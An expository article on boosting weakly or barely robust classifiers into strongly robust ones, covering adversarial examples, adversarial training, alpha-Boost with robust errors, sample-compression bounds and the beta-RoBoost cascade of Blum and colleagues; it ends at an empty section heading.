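# Boosting weakly robust classifiers into strongly robust ones: what is proved, what it assumes, and what it means for neural networks

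## What is a robust classifier, and what would it mean to boost one?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or files into safe and malicious. It is robust if its answer stays right when somebody alters the input within stated limits. Boosting is a family of methods for building one good classifier out of many poor ones. Learning theorists developed it around 1990 for accuracy on ordinary data. Whether it also works for robustness is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on how "poor" is defined.

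Image classifiers can be very accurate without being robust at all. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each value in a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (caption to the same picture in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). An input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong is called an adversarial example.

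Goodfellow and colleagues chose the alteration by computing, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce). They then moved every value by the same small amount in that direction. They explain the effect using a model that adds up n input values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. Changing every value by γ, with signs chosen to match the weights, shifts the sum by γmn. With 100,000 values and γ = 0.007, the shift is 700 times a typical weight, although no single value has changed noticeably. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel. They argue that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to the same effect.

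### Stability and correctness

To prove anything about robustness one first has to write down what the adversary may do. For each input x, the perturbation set U(x) contains all the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. The standard case is a ball of radius γ: everything within distance γ of x, where the distance between two images is often the largest change to any single value. Examples (x, y), an input with its correct label, come from some unknown distribution. Three probabilities over a random example then describe a classifier h:

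Natural error: err(h) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ]

Robust error: R(h) = Pr[ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ]

Robust fraction: β(h) = Pr[ h(z) = h(x) for every z in U(x) ]

The definitions behind these formulas come from *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022). Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. The adversary knows h, and an example counts as an error if h misclassifies even one z in U(x).

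The definition of the robust fraction β does not include the correct label y, so a classifier can have a high β and still be inaccurate. A classifier that labels every image "panda" has β = 1, because no perturbation can change its output. If a tenth of the images show pandas, its natural error and robust error are both 90%. A network with ordinary training tends to have the opposite fault, with a natural error of a few percent and a β near zero.

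The two properties do combine, though. If h is right on x and stable on U(x), it is right on all of U(x). The stable examples make up a share β of the whole, and h can be wrong on at most a share err(h), so

1 − R(h) ≥ β(h) − err(h).

A classifier with a robust fraction of 60% and a natural error of 5% therefore has a robust accuracy of at least 55%. Its robust accuracy is also at most 60%, provided that each x belongs to its own perturbation set U(x), because a classifier that is right everywhere on U(x) is also constant there. The robust fraction and the robust accuracy are nearly equal when the natural error is small, but they can be far apart when it is large. For example, a constant classifier has a robust fraction of 100% however often it is wrong.

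A problem is robustly realizable if some classifier in the class under study has zero robust error. Blum and colleagues assume this for all their results. It is a strong assumption. Two examples with different labels cannot share a possible perturbation, because no single answer on the shared input could be right for both. With balls of radius γ, every panda must lie more than 2γ from every gibbon.

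### Adversarial training

The obvious way to get a robust classifier is to train on the worst case directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two layers. For a network with parameters θ and loss L, choose θ to minimize

the average over examples of max { L(θ, z, y) : z in U(x) }.

Adversarial training alternates between the inner maximum and the outer minimum. At each step, it attacks the network by perturbing the current batch of images to raise the loss. It then trains the network as usual, adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

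Nobody expects to compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back into U(x) if it has left. To see how good the approximation was, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find points with much higher loss, but it does not prove that none exist, and they concede that the search could have missed isolated ones.

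Theorists work with an idealized version. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, defines a robust empirical risk minimizer, or RERM, as a procedure that returns the member of a class of classifiers with the fewest robust errors on the training set. In symbols, given examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), it picks the h that minimizes

(1/m) × the number of i for which h(z) ≠ yᵢ for some z in U(xᵢ).

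Adversarial training approximates this in two ways. It uses a smooth loss instead of counting mistakes, and it checks only the z that its search found instead of every z in U(x). A low loss under attack at the end of training means that one kind of search found few points with high loss.

Even the crude version greatly reduces errors on the attack it trains against. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples made with the one-step method. Adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, so the gain came from aiming the perturbations rather than from training on perturbed images.

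### How rich a class is, and whether the learner may leave it

A true RERM would still only count errors on the training set, and what matters is the error on fresh examples. How well training error predicts error on fresh examples depends on how rich the class of classifiers is. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension d (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some member of the class produces exactly those labels, and d is the size of the largest set it shatters.

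A threshold classifier on a line answers + at or above some point a and − below it. The class of these classifiers shatters any single input, because one threshold gives it + and another gives it −. It can't shatter two inputs, because no threshold gives + to the left one and − to the right one, so d = 1. Without an adversary, a class is learnable exactly when d is finite.

The dual VC dimension d* swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. For example, let the inputs be the sixteen strings of four bits, and let the class have four classifiers, the i-th of which outputs the i-th bit. Every combination of answers from the four classifiers occurs at some string, so d* = 4. The VC dimension d is 2. On the strings 0011 and 0101, the four classifiers give 00, 01, 10 and 11, which is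 every labelling of two strings, but producing every labelling of three strings would take eight classifiers. With 1,024 bits, d is 10 and d* is 1,024.

So the dual dimension, d*, can be exponentially larger than the ordinary dimension, d, though it is always below 2 to the power d + 1. Montasser notes that for many natural classes, including linear classifiers, the two are equal or polynomially related. The gap matters because some bounds on the data needed for robust learning contain d*, and a bound that contains 1,024 is much weaker than the same bound with 10 in its place.

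A learner is proper if it must return a member of the class and improper if it may return something else, typically a majority vote of members. For example, suppose each classifier in the class answers + on one interval of the line and − elsewhere. A majority vote of the intervals from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3 and from 0 to 3 answers + on two separate pieces, which no single interval can do. Improper learners are not needed in ordinary learning, but they sometimes are in robust learning. Montasser gives a class that an improper learner can learn robustly but no proper learner can, with any amount of data.

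Boosting also treats the learner as a black box. In each call, the booster gives the learner a set of labelled examples and gets back a classifier, without using how the learner produced it. A theorem about black-box calls therefore applies to neural networks as well as decision trees, provided the learner satisfies the guarantee the theorem assumes. The natural measures of a booster's efficiency are the numbers of calls and training examples it needs.

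### Boosting accuracy

The original boosting question was about ordinary accuracy, without an adversary. A strong learner reaches any chosen error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough data. A weak learner does only slightly better than a coin toss, but does so on every distribution of examples. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a weak learner is enough to build a strong one. Kearns (1988), in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a write-up for a class project, set out the problem and ruled out the most tempting answer, running the weak learner many times on the same distribution and taking a majority vote.

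In his counterexample, inputs are strings of five bits, and the correct answer is + whenever the first bit is 1. The learner starts from the rule "all five bits must be 1", drops the requirement on any bit that is 0 in a positive example, and stops as soon as its rule accepts somewhat more than half of the positive examples. Suppose 10111 makes up 51% of the positive examples, 11110 makes up 1%, and two other strings make up the rest. In a typical run, the learner sees 10111 first, drops the requirement on the second bit, and stops because its rule now accepts 51%. Nearly every run ends with a rule that still requires the last bit to be 1. Because the runs share this mistake, the vote rejects 11110 even after a million runs.

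Kearns also showed why the requirement must include the phrase "on every distribution". A learner could classify an easy 1% of the examples correctly and guess on the others. It would do better than chance, but if the others are hard enough (Kearns's own example relies on a cryptographic assumption), no method can improve on it by much. This learner fails the requirement because it does no better than chance on a distribution that leaves out the easy 1%.

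Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that weak and strong learning are equivalent. His booster changes the data between calls to the weak learner. The first call uses the original distribution and returns a classifier h₁. For the second call, the booster filters the examples so that h₁ is right on exactly half of them. On these examples h₁ is no better than random guessing, so the learner has to return a different classifier. The third call uses only examples on which the first two classifiers disagree. The booster then takes a majority vote of the three classifiers. If each has error at most a on its own distribution, the vote has error at most 3a² − 2a³ on the original one.

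From a = 40%, that gives 35.2%. The improvement is small, but repeating the procedure with the three-way vote as the new learner gives 28.4%, then 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8% and 0.24%. Six levels take at most 3⁶ = 729 calls to the weak learner, not counting the extra examples that the filtering throws away. A learner that is right 51% of the time also works, but it needs more levels.

Yoav Freund soon replaced the nested votes with a single large one, and he and Schapire later developed AdaBoost, the version now in textbooks. AdaBoost gives every training example a weight. After each round, it raises the weights of the examples the latest classifier got wrong and runs the learner again on the reweighted data. The final prediction is a vote in which more accurate classifiers count for more.

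Suppose instead that a learner returns classifiers that are right on nearly all unperturbed examples but stable on only 10% of them. By the inequality above and its converse, their robust accuracy is at most 10%, so their robust error is at least 90%, whereas classical boosting starts from an error below one half. A majority vote among such classifiers could fail under attack on almost every example, even though each one is nearly perfect on clean data. But each classifier is stable in some region, and the booster can choose which examples the learner gets next. Blum and colleagues asked whether repeated black-box calls to a learner that is robust on 10% of the data can produce a predictor that is robust on 90%.

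## Does ordinary boosting work if the learner is robust on more than half of the data?

Yes, classical boosting turns a learner into a strongly robust one if, on every distribution, the learner's robust error is below one half by at least a fixed margin κ, called its edge. For example, a learner with a robust error of at most 40% has an edge of 0.1. The algorithm changes only in what counts as a mistake. The learner needs to be robust only to the perturbations in U(x), the same ones the final predictor is meant to handle.

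The robust accuracy has to exceed one half. Blum and colleagues describe this case as a robust fraction β above one half, but this is guaranteed to be enough only if β exceeds one half by more than the natural error.

### α-Boost with robust errors

The booster is α-Boost, from section 6.4.2 of Schapire and Freund's textbook *Boosting* (2012). It is simpler than AdaBoost, because all voters count equally and the weights always change by the same factor. Call a classifier robustly correct on an example (x, y) if it answers y at every z in U(x). The booster starts with n training examples, gives each the weight 1/n, and fixes a number α > 0. Each round t then has four steps:

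1. Draw a sample from the training set, with probabilities equal to the current weights, and call the learner on it to get a classifier hₜ.
2. Check that the robust error of hₜ on the weighted training set is at most 1/2 − κ. If it is higher, draw a new sample and call the learner again.
3. Multiply the weight of every example on which hₜ is robustly correct by e^(−2α), and leave the other weights alone.
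4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

After T rounds, the booster outputs the majority vote of h₁, …, h_T.

Ordinary boosting lowers the weight of an example whenever hₜ is right on x itself. Here, an example keeps its full weight if hₜ classifies it correctly but an adversary can perturb it to cause an error. With κ = 0.1, the best choice of α makes the factor e^(−2α) equal to 2/3. If hₜ is robustly correct on examples that carry 60% of the weight, step 3 cuts their weight to 40% of the original total, which equals the weight of the others. On the new weights hₜ has a robust error of exactly one half, so the learner cannot meet its guarantee by returning hₜ again. Schapire's second call to the learner used the same trick for ordinary errors.

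Robust realizability still holds after reweighting, because all the weight stays on training examples and some classifier in the class is robustly correct on all of them. The learner's guarantee therefore applies in every round.

The theorem assumes an exact check of whether hₜ is right on all of U(x). If the booster relies on an attack instead, as adversarial training does, and the attack misses a z in U(x) that hₜ gets wrong, the booster will lower the weight on x when it should have kept it.

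### Why the vote is robust

Suppose more than half of the voters are robustly correct on x. By definition, each of them predicts y at every z in U(x), so the majority vote is correct on all of U(x). This holds even if the adversary knows every voter and chooses z to attack the vote as a whole, because no z in U(x) changes those voters' predictions. If the voters have unequal weights, the same argument works when the robustly correct voters hold more than half of the total weight.

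It remains to show that α-Boost gives every training example a robustly correct majority. Leave out the rescaling in step 4 and follow the total weight, which starts at 1. In each round, the examples on which hₜ is robustly correct hold at least a share 1/2 + κ of the total. The round therefore multiplies the total by at most

(1/2 − κ) + (1/2 + κ)e^(−2α).

Now take an example that has no robustly correct majority after T rounds. At most T/2 of the classifiers were robustly correct on it, so its weight is still at least e^(−αT)/n. A single example cannot weigh more than the total, so

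e^(−αT)/n ≤ [(1/2 − κ) + (1/2 + κ)e^(−2α)]^T.

Multiplying both sides by n·e^(αT) gives

1 ≤ n[(1/2 − κ)e^α + (1/2 + κ)e^(−α)]^T.

The bracket is smallest when e^(2α) = (1/2 + κ)/(1/2 − κ). It then equals √(1 − 4κ²), which is at most e^(−2κ²). So an example without a robustly correct majority can exist only if 1 ≤ n·e^(−2κ²T), and that is false as soon as

T > ln(n)/(2κ²).

With n = 10,000 training examples and a robust error of 0.4, κ is 0.1 and the formula gives 9.21/0.02 ≈ 460.5, so the vote has zero robust error on the training set after 461 rounds. A hundred times as much data raises the number of rounds only to 691. The edge has a much larger effect. On 10,000 examples, a learner with a robust error of one third needs 166 rounds, and one with a robust error of 0.49 needs 46,052.

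This calculation uses only whether each classifier is robustly correct on each example, so it doesn't depend on what the perturbations look like. The proof is the ordinary boosting proof with "correct" replaced by "robustly correct".

### Why one half

When each voter is robust on more than half of the data, their majority vote can be robust on all of it. Suppose the data is split into three equal parts, A, B and C, and one voter is robustly correct on A and B, another on B and C, and a third on C and A. Each voter has a robust error of one third, but two of them are robustly correct on every example, so the majority vote is too.

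Now suppose each voter is robustly correct on only one part, and that part is different for each voter. Every example then has one reliable voter and two that an adversary can mislead. If the same perturbation misleads both, they outvote the reliable one. This can happen on every example, and the vote then has a robust error of 100%, even though each voter's robust error is only 67%.

A robustly correct majority is sufficient for a robust vote but not necessary. Suppose that x has three possible perturbations and each of three voters is wrong at a different one. No voter is robustly correct on x, but at each perturbation two of the three are right, so the vote is robust. α-Boost can't exploit this, because it records only whether a classifier is robustly correct on x, not where in U(x) it fails. Neural networks, however, often fail at the same places. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for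 Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale, 2021) cites earlier findings that adversarial examples for one network often work on another trained separately.

One half is also the exact limit of the majority argument, which is easiest to see as a game. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, derived boosting from an algorithm for playing repeated games. In the robust version, one player picks a training example and the other picks a classifier. The second player wins if the classifier is robustly correct on the example. An edge of κ on every distribution means that, for any distribution over examples, some classifier is robustly correct with probability at least 1/2 + κ. By von Neumann's minmax theorem, there is then a single distribution over classifiers such that, on every example, a classifier drawn from it is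 robustly correct with at least that probability. The probabilities in this distribution are the voting weights.

The converse follows by averaging. Suppose that on some distribution of examples, every classifier the learner can return is robustly correct on at most half. Then for any voting weights, the share of the weight on robustly correct classifiers, averaged over that distribution, is at most half, so it can't be more than half on every example. A learner that is robustly correct on less than half of the data needs another way to combine its classifiers.

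### From the training set to new data

So far, the vote is known to be perfect only on the training set, and a predictor that had memorized those examples and all their perturbations would do equally well there. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) uses sample compression to show that the vote also does well on new data. If a predictor can be rebuilt from a few of the training examples, it is unlikely to have got all the others right by luck.

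Suppose that a fixed rule rebuilds the predictor from an ordered list of k of the n training examples, and that the predictor has zero robust error on all n. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error on new data is at most

(k ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k).

The proof first fixes which k examples go into the list. The predictor depends only on those, so the other n − k examples are fresh test data. If its true robust error is above ε, the probability that it makes no robust errors on them is at most (1 − ε)^(n−k) ≤ e^(−ε(n−k)). There are n^k possible lists, so the probability that any of them yields a predictor with robust error above ε that makes no robust errors on its test data is at most n^k·e^(−ε(n−k)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. Learning theorists had long used this argument for ordinary errors. It also works for robust errors because a predictor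 either makes one on an example or does not, however many perturbations U(x) contains.

A boosted vote fits this scheme if the learner always returns the same classifier for the same sample. If each call uses m₀ examples, m₀T examples are enough to rebuild the vote. If m₀ = 20, the robust error is 0.4 and δ = 0.05, then with 10,000 training examples the 461 voters use up to 9,220 of them, and the bound is above 1, so it is uninformative. The bound is 19% with a million examples and 2.6% with ten million. If each voter is a neural network that trains on the full training set, k is at least n, so the bound doesn't apply however many examples there are.

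Combining the round count with this bound gives a lemma that Blum and colleagues state and credit to Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro. Call a learner a (1/3, 1/3) robust learner if, given m₀ examples from any robustly realizable distribution, it returns with probability at least 2/3 a classifier whose robust error is at most 1/3. α-Boost then reaches robust error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, using

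n = O( (m₀/ε) log²(m₀/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ) )

training examples and

O( log n × (log(1/δ) + log log n) )

calls to the learner. The notation O(·) leaves out constant factors. Halving the target error roughly doubles the data.

The log n factor in the number of calls comes from the rounds, and the other factor comes from step 2, because the learner may fail a third of the time. The proof uses α = 1/8 and 1 + 48 ln n rounds, or about 443 rounds for 10,000 examples. The formula above gives 166 because it assumes the best α. The chance that nine attempts all fail is at most 1 in 3⁹, or 1 in 19,683, so with nine attempts per round, all 443 rounds succeed with probability above 97%, using at most 3,987 calls.

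### Getting a weakly robust learner from a class of finite VC dimension

The lemma assumes a weakly robust learner. Montasser and colleagues also asked whether one can learn robustly given only a class of finite VC dimension d and a robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM) for it. This is difficult because a small d limits the patterns that ordinary errors can form on the data, but the patterns of robust errors can be arbitrarily rich even when d = 1. This richness also underlies their example of a class that no proper learner can learn. They solve the problem by converting robust errors into ordinary ones in four stages.

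*Adding perturbed copies.* The construction replaces each training example (x, y) with all the pairs (z, y) for z in U(x). A predictor with no ordinary errors on the enlarged set has no robust errors on the original one. The enlarged set is usually infinite, but only finitely many classifiers can enter the vote, namely those that the RERM returns on subsamples of a fixed size proportional to d. Two copies are interchangeable if exactly the same classifiers get them wrong, so it is enough to keep one copy for each pattern of errors. There are at most (e²n/d)^(d·d*) patterns. The dual VC dimension d* appears because it limits how many different patterns of outputs a fixed set of classifiers can produce as the input varies.

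*Boosting.* α-Boost now runs on the copies, counting ordinary errors. Whatever weights it puts on the copies, it needs a classifier with weighted error below 1/3. By ordinary learning theory, there is a small set of copies such that every classifier in the class that fits the set has error below 1/3 under those weights. Running the RERM on the training examples these copies came from gives a classifier that is correct on all perturbations of those examples, so it fits the set and has error below 1/3. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of copies, at least 5/9 of the votes are correct on every copy.

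Unlike the version with robust errors, this boosting only requires a majority at each z separately, and different voters can form that majority at different z. It can therefore produce a robust vote in cases like the one above, where three voters each fail at a different perturbation.

*Thinning the vote.* The vote now has so many members that rebuilding it takes on the order of d²·d*·log(n/d) examples. It can be shrunk by randomly drawing a number of voters proportional to d* from the full list. At least one such draw changes the share of correct votes by less than 1/18 at every possible input. Since at least 5/9 of the full vote is correct on every copy, and 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the smaller vote still has a correct majority on every copy. Rebuilding it takes only on the order of d·d* examples, which does not grow with n.

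*Compression.* Putting k of order d·d* into the compression bound shows that

O( (d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ) )

training examples are enough. So every class that is learnable without an adversary is also robustly learnable, for any perturbation sets, though possibly with much more data. For the earlier class whose classifiers each output one of 1,024 bits, d·d* is 10,240. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the dependence on d could be linear, a question that theorists took up again in August and September 2026.

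The procedure proves that the data suffice, but it is far too slow to run. It calls the RERM on the order of n^d times, or about 10⁴⁰ times for 10,000 examples and d = 10. Montasser and colleagues concede that the rule may not be practical.

The requirements are milder when each perturbation set is finite and small. With 10,000 examples and at most 1,000 perturbations of each, there are at most ten million copies, and the booster can keep them all. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so ten million copies need about 1.75 times as many rounds as the 10,000 examples alone. The resulting bound on the amount of training data needed grows a little faster than the logarithm of the number of perturbations per example. An earlier bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour grows slightly faster than the number of perturbations itself.

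Montasser and colleagues also drop the assumption of robust realizability. They first find the largest part of the training set on which some classifier in the class has zero robust error, then run α-Boost on that part using robust errors. The final vote makes no more robust errors on the whole training set than the best classifier in the class does. On new data, its robust error exceeds that of the best classifier by at most ε. The amount of data needed now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, apart from logarithms. For ε = 5%, that factor is 400 instead of 20. Finding the largest such part of the training set also requires more than a weak learner, because it is robust empirical risk minimization.

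### More than two classes

With two classes, every wrong vote goes to the same wrong label. With a thousand, wrong votes may scatter, and the correct label can come first with less than half of the vote. Abernethy and colleagues define a robust weak learner that allows for this. Take an example x with correct label y, a wrong label y′ and a classifier h. Their robust loss is

(1 if h answers y′ at some z in U(x), otherwise 0) − (1 if h answers y at every z in U(x), otherwise 0).

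The loss is −1 if h is robustly correct, +1 if the adversary can make it answer y′, and 0 if the adversary can force an error but never y′. The booster assigns weights to pairs of a training example and a wrong label for it. For any such weights, a robust weak learner must return a classifier whose average loss is at most −2κ, for some fixed κ > 0. With two classes and robust error R, the average loss is 2R − 1, so the condition becomes R ≤ 1/2 − κ, as before.

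With more than two classes, a learner can meet the condition even if it is robust on less than half of the data. Suppose the weights pair each image with one wrong label. The classifier is robustly correct on 40% of the images, the adversary can force the paired label on 30%, and it can force only other wrong labels on the remaining 30%. The average loss is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which gives κ = 0.05 even though the robust error is 60%. But the learner must meet the condition for every set of weights, including those that pair each image with the wrong label the adversary can most easily force.

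Abernethy and colleagues prove that a learner that is robust on more than half of the data is enough by reducing the problem to standard multiclass boosting, which allows classifiers that output several labels at once. They turn each classifier h into a new one that is defined only on the training inputs. Its output on x includes the correct label y if h outputs y on all of U(x), and it includes a wrong label if h outputs that label anywhere in U(x). If h outputs "cat" on a picture of a cat, but "dog" on one perturbation of it and "fox" on another, the new classifier outputs "dog" and "fox" but not "cat". The ordinary loss of the new classifier equals the robust loss of h, so a robust weak learner for the original classifiers is an ordinary weak learner for the new ones.

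A standard minmax argument then proves that there are voting weights for which, on every training example, the correct label gets more weight from the new classifiers than any wrong label does. Algorithms for repeated games, like Freund and Schapire's, can compute these weights. With these weights, for each wrong label y′, the original classifiers that are robustly correct have more total weight than those the adversary can push to y′. At any z in U(x), all the robustly correct classifiers predict y, and only those the adversary can push to y′ predict y′, so y gets more weight than any wrong label.

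The theorem covers only the training set. Abernethy and colleagues give no bound for new data because they consider existing bounds for deep networks too loose, even without an adversary. They rely on experiments instead.

The definition also takes a lot of computation to apply. With 10,000 images and 1,000 classes, there are 9.99 million pairs of an image and a wrong label, and checking a classifier can take 999 searches per image, one for each wrong label. Abernethy and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version that needs only one search per image, for a perturbation that produces any wrong label. In this version the loss is +1 if such a perturbation exists and −1 if it does not, so the average is negative only when the robust error is below one half. This version no longer allows for scattered votes and again needs a learner that is robust on more than half of every distribution.

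## How can a learner that is robust on only a tenth of the data be boosted?

Blum and colleagues boost such a learner by replacing the vote with a cascade, a list of classifiers in which the first one that does not abstain gives the answer. Each classifier answers only where its answer is sure to be stable. In the earlier example, three classifiers are each reliable on a different third of the data, so the two unreliable ones can outvote the reliable one. If each abstains outside its own third, the reliable one gives the answer.

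Learners of this kind are common in practice. Blum and colleagues report that in 2022 the best robust accuracy on the public leaderboard RobustBench was about 66% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and about 38% for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The ImageNet figure is below the 50% that α-Boost needs.

To make a cascade work, the booster must ensure that each classifier can determine when to abstain using only the input it receives, which the adversary may have altered. It must also ensure that each new classifier is reliable on examples that the earlier ones do not handle.

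### What the learner has to guarantee

Write c(x) for the correct label of x. A learner is (β, ε′, δ)-barely robust if there is some number of examples, m, from which it returns a suitable classifier h with probability at least 1 − δ, on every distribution where c has zero robust error. To be suitable, h has to meet two conditions:

Pr[ h(x̃) = h(x) for every x̃ in U⁻¹(U)(x) ] ≥ β

Pr[ h(x) ≠ c(x) ] ≤ ε′

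The doubled perturbation set U⁻¹(U)(x) contains every natural input x̃ that shares at least one possible perturbation z with x. If the perturbation sets are balls of radius γ, the doubled set is the ball of radius 2γ around x.

The first condition therefore requires a robust fraction of at least β at twice the radius that the final predictor must withstand. Blum and colleagues give a counterexample showing that stability on U(x) alone is not enough. The second condition limits the natural error. As before, the two conditions imply that h is stable and correct on at least a fraction β − ε′ of the data.

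A barely robust learner must succeed on every distribution, just as a weak learner must. Suppose a network is stable only on photographs with a plain background, which make up a tenth of the data. Once the booster removes those photographs, the network is robust on none of the rest. The learner must then return a new classifier that is stable on a tenth of the remaining photographs and has low natural error on them.

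### When a classifier should abstain

Given a classifier h, Blum and colleagues define a selective classifier G. On receiving z, G checks whether h gives the same answer on every input in U⁻¹(z), the set of inputs that the adversary could have turned into z. If so, G gives that answer. Otherwise it abstains. When the perturbation sets are balls of radius γ, U⁻¹(z) is the ball of radius γ around z, so G can determine this set without access to the original x.

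Suppose that h is constant on the ball of radius 2γ around x, and the adversary replaces x with some z within distance γ of x. Every point within γ of z is within 2γ of x, so h equals h(x) on the whole ball of radius γ around z. G therefore outputs h(x) rather than abstaining, whichever z the adversary picks.

Now let x be any input, whether or not h is stable around it. Since z is within γ of x, x is in the ball around z. If G answers, h gives the same answer on that whole ball, including x, so the answer must be h(x). An adversary can make G abstain on some inputs, but cannot make it give any answer other than h(x). G can therefore be wrong only if h was already wrong on the unaltered x.

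For example, let h answer + at or above 0 on a line and − below 0, and let γ = 1. Then G answers + at or above 1 and − below −1, and it abstains in between. The adversary can move an input at 2.5 anywhere between 1.5 and 3.5, and G answers + throughout. The adversary can move an input at 0.5 as far as −0.5, where h would wrongly answer − but G abstains.

G's caution makes it abstain on some perturbed inputs that h classifies correctly. For example, an adversary can move an input at 1.5 only to points between 0.5 and 2.5, and h is right on all of them. But if the adversary moves the input to 0.5, G abstains, because an input at −0.5 could also have been moved there. Only inputs at a distance of at least 2 from the boundary are sure to get an answer.

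### β-RoBoost, step by step

The algorithm, β-RoBoost, starts from a target robust error ε and an allowed failure probability δ. It plans for T = ln(2/ε)/β rounds, rounded up, and requires the learner to have natural error at most ε′ = βε/2. Call an example covered if at least one classifier so far is constant on its doubled perturbation set. Each round t then has three steps:

1. Draw labelled examples from the original distribution and discard the covered ones until m uncovered examples remain.
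2. If this takes more than 4m/ε draws, stop, because few uncovered examples are left.
3. Call the learner on the m uncovered examples to get a classifier hₜ.

In the first round nothing is covered yet, so the learner trains on ordinary data. The final predictor is the cascade of the selective classifiers G₁, …, G_T. On an input z, it tries them in that order and returns the first answer. (The published pseudocode gives the limit in step 2 as 4/ε draws, but the proof needs 4m/ε for the whole round. With a limit of 4/ε on the search for each single example, a search could fail about one time in eight while 5% of the data was still uncovered and the target was 10%.)

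Step 1 does not use the labels, so the booster discards an example on which h₁ is stable even if h₁ is wrong, and no later classifier trains on it. AdaBoost and α-Boost, by contrast, keep the full weight on mistakes. Training on such an example again would not help here, because G₁ comes first in the cascade and will output its wrong answer before any later classifier runs.

During training, the booster checks whether hₜ is constant within 2γ of a training example. When the cascade is in use, it checks whether hₜ is constant within γ of the input. The proof assumes that both checks are exact, which for a neural network requires certificates that can take a lot of computation.

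### Why the cascade is robust

The proof bounds the share of examples that stay uncovered and the share on which some classifier in the cascade gives a wrong answer.

Let pₜ be the share of the original distribution still uncovered after round t, with p₀ = 1. In round t the learner trains only on uncovered examples, and its classifier must be stable on at least a share β of them. So pₜ ≤ (1 − β)pₜ₋₁, and after T rounds the uncovered share is at most (1 − β)^T.

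Now suppose the adversary turns x into z and Gₜ gives the cascade's wrong answer. All the earlier selective classifiers must have abstained on z. None of the earlier classifiers can have been stable around x, because the selective version of a stable classifier would have answered. So x was still uncovered when round t began. Because Gₜ can only answer hₜ(x), hₜ must misclassify the unaltered x.

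Among the examples that were uncovered when round t began, hₜ misclassifies a share of at most ε′. Those examples make up at most (1 − β)^(t−1) of the original distribution, so wrong answers from Gₜ affect at most (1 − β)^(t−1)·ε′ of it. Adding up the rounds gives

ε′ × [1 + (1 − β) + (1 − β)² + …] = ε′/β.

The cascade can also fail because every selective classifier abstains. The adversary can bring this about only if x is uncovered after round T, and the proof counts all such examples as errors. Altogether,

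robust error ≤ ε′/β + (1 − β)^T.

Setting ε′ = βε/2 makes the first term ε/2. Setting T = ln(2/ε)/β makes the second term at most ε/2, because 1 − β is at most e^(−β). The resulting bound is the main theorem of Blum and colleagues, and it holds for any perturbation sets and any number of classes.

The probability of failure also splits into two halves. Each of the T calls to the learner may fail with probability at most δ/(2T), which adds up to δ/2. The other δ/2 covers searches that need too many draws. While at least ε/2 of the distribution is uncovered, finding m uncovered examples takes at most 2m/ε draws on average. The chance of needing more than twice that many is at most e^(−m/4), so the algorithm uses at least 4 ln(2T/δ) examples per round, even if the learner needs fewer. If a search reaches the limit, the uncovered share is almost certainly below ε/2, and the shorter cascade meets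 the same bound.

### From 10% to 90%

Suppose the learner is stable on a tenth of any distribution (β = 0.1) and the target robust error is 10% (ε = 0.1). Boosting then takes ln(2/ε)/β = ln 20/0.1 ≈ 30 calls. The uncovered share is at most 90% after the first call, 34.9% after ten, 12.2% after twenty and 4.2% after thirty. The natural error has to be at most 0.1 × 0.1/2 = 0.5% on every filtered distribution, so wrong answers add at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. The total robust error is at most about 9.2%.

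The bound on the amount of data is 4Tm/ε, or 1,200 times the learner's sample size m. If the learner needs 10,000 examples per call, that is 12 million labelled examples. The bound is pessimistic because the early rounds discard very few examples. If every classifier covers exactly a tenth of what remains, the booster draws about 203 × m examples on average, or about two million. The last round alone takes about 21 × m draws, because only one example in 21 is still uncovered.

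Lowering the target robust error from 10% to 5% raises the number of calls only from 30 to 37, but it halves the permitted natural error to 0.25%. A learner usually needs more data to reach a lower natural error, so m grows too. A smaller β also requires more calls and a lower natural error. With β = 1% and a target of 10%, β-RoBoost makes 300 calls, and the natural error must be at most 0.05%.

This limit on natural error is hard to meet, because the learner has to be 99.5% accurate on the leftover examples at every stage, and those may well be the difficult ones. But a cascade needs some limit of this kind. Without one, the definition of a barely robust learner would allow a classifier with natural error β to be stable on exactly the examples it gets wrong. With β = 10%, h₁ could cover a tenth of the data and misclassify all of it, h₂ could do the same to a tenth of the remainder, and so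 on. After 30 rounds, the cascade would cover 96% of the data and be wrong on all of that.

### Adding α-Boost

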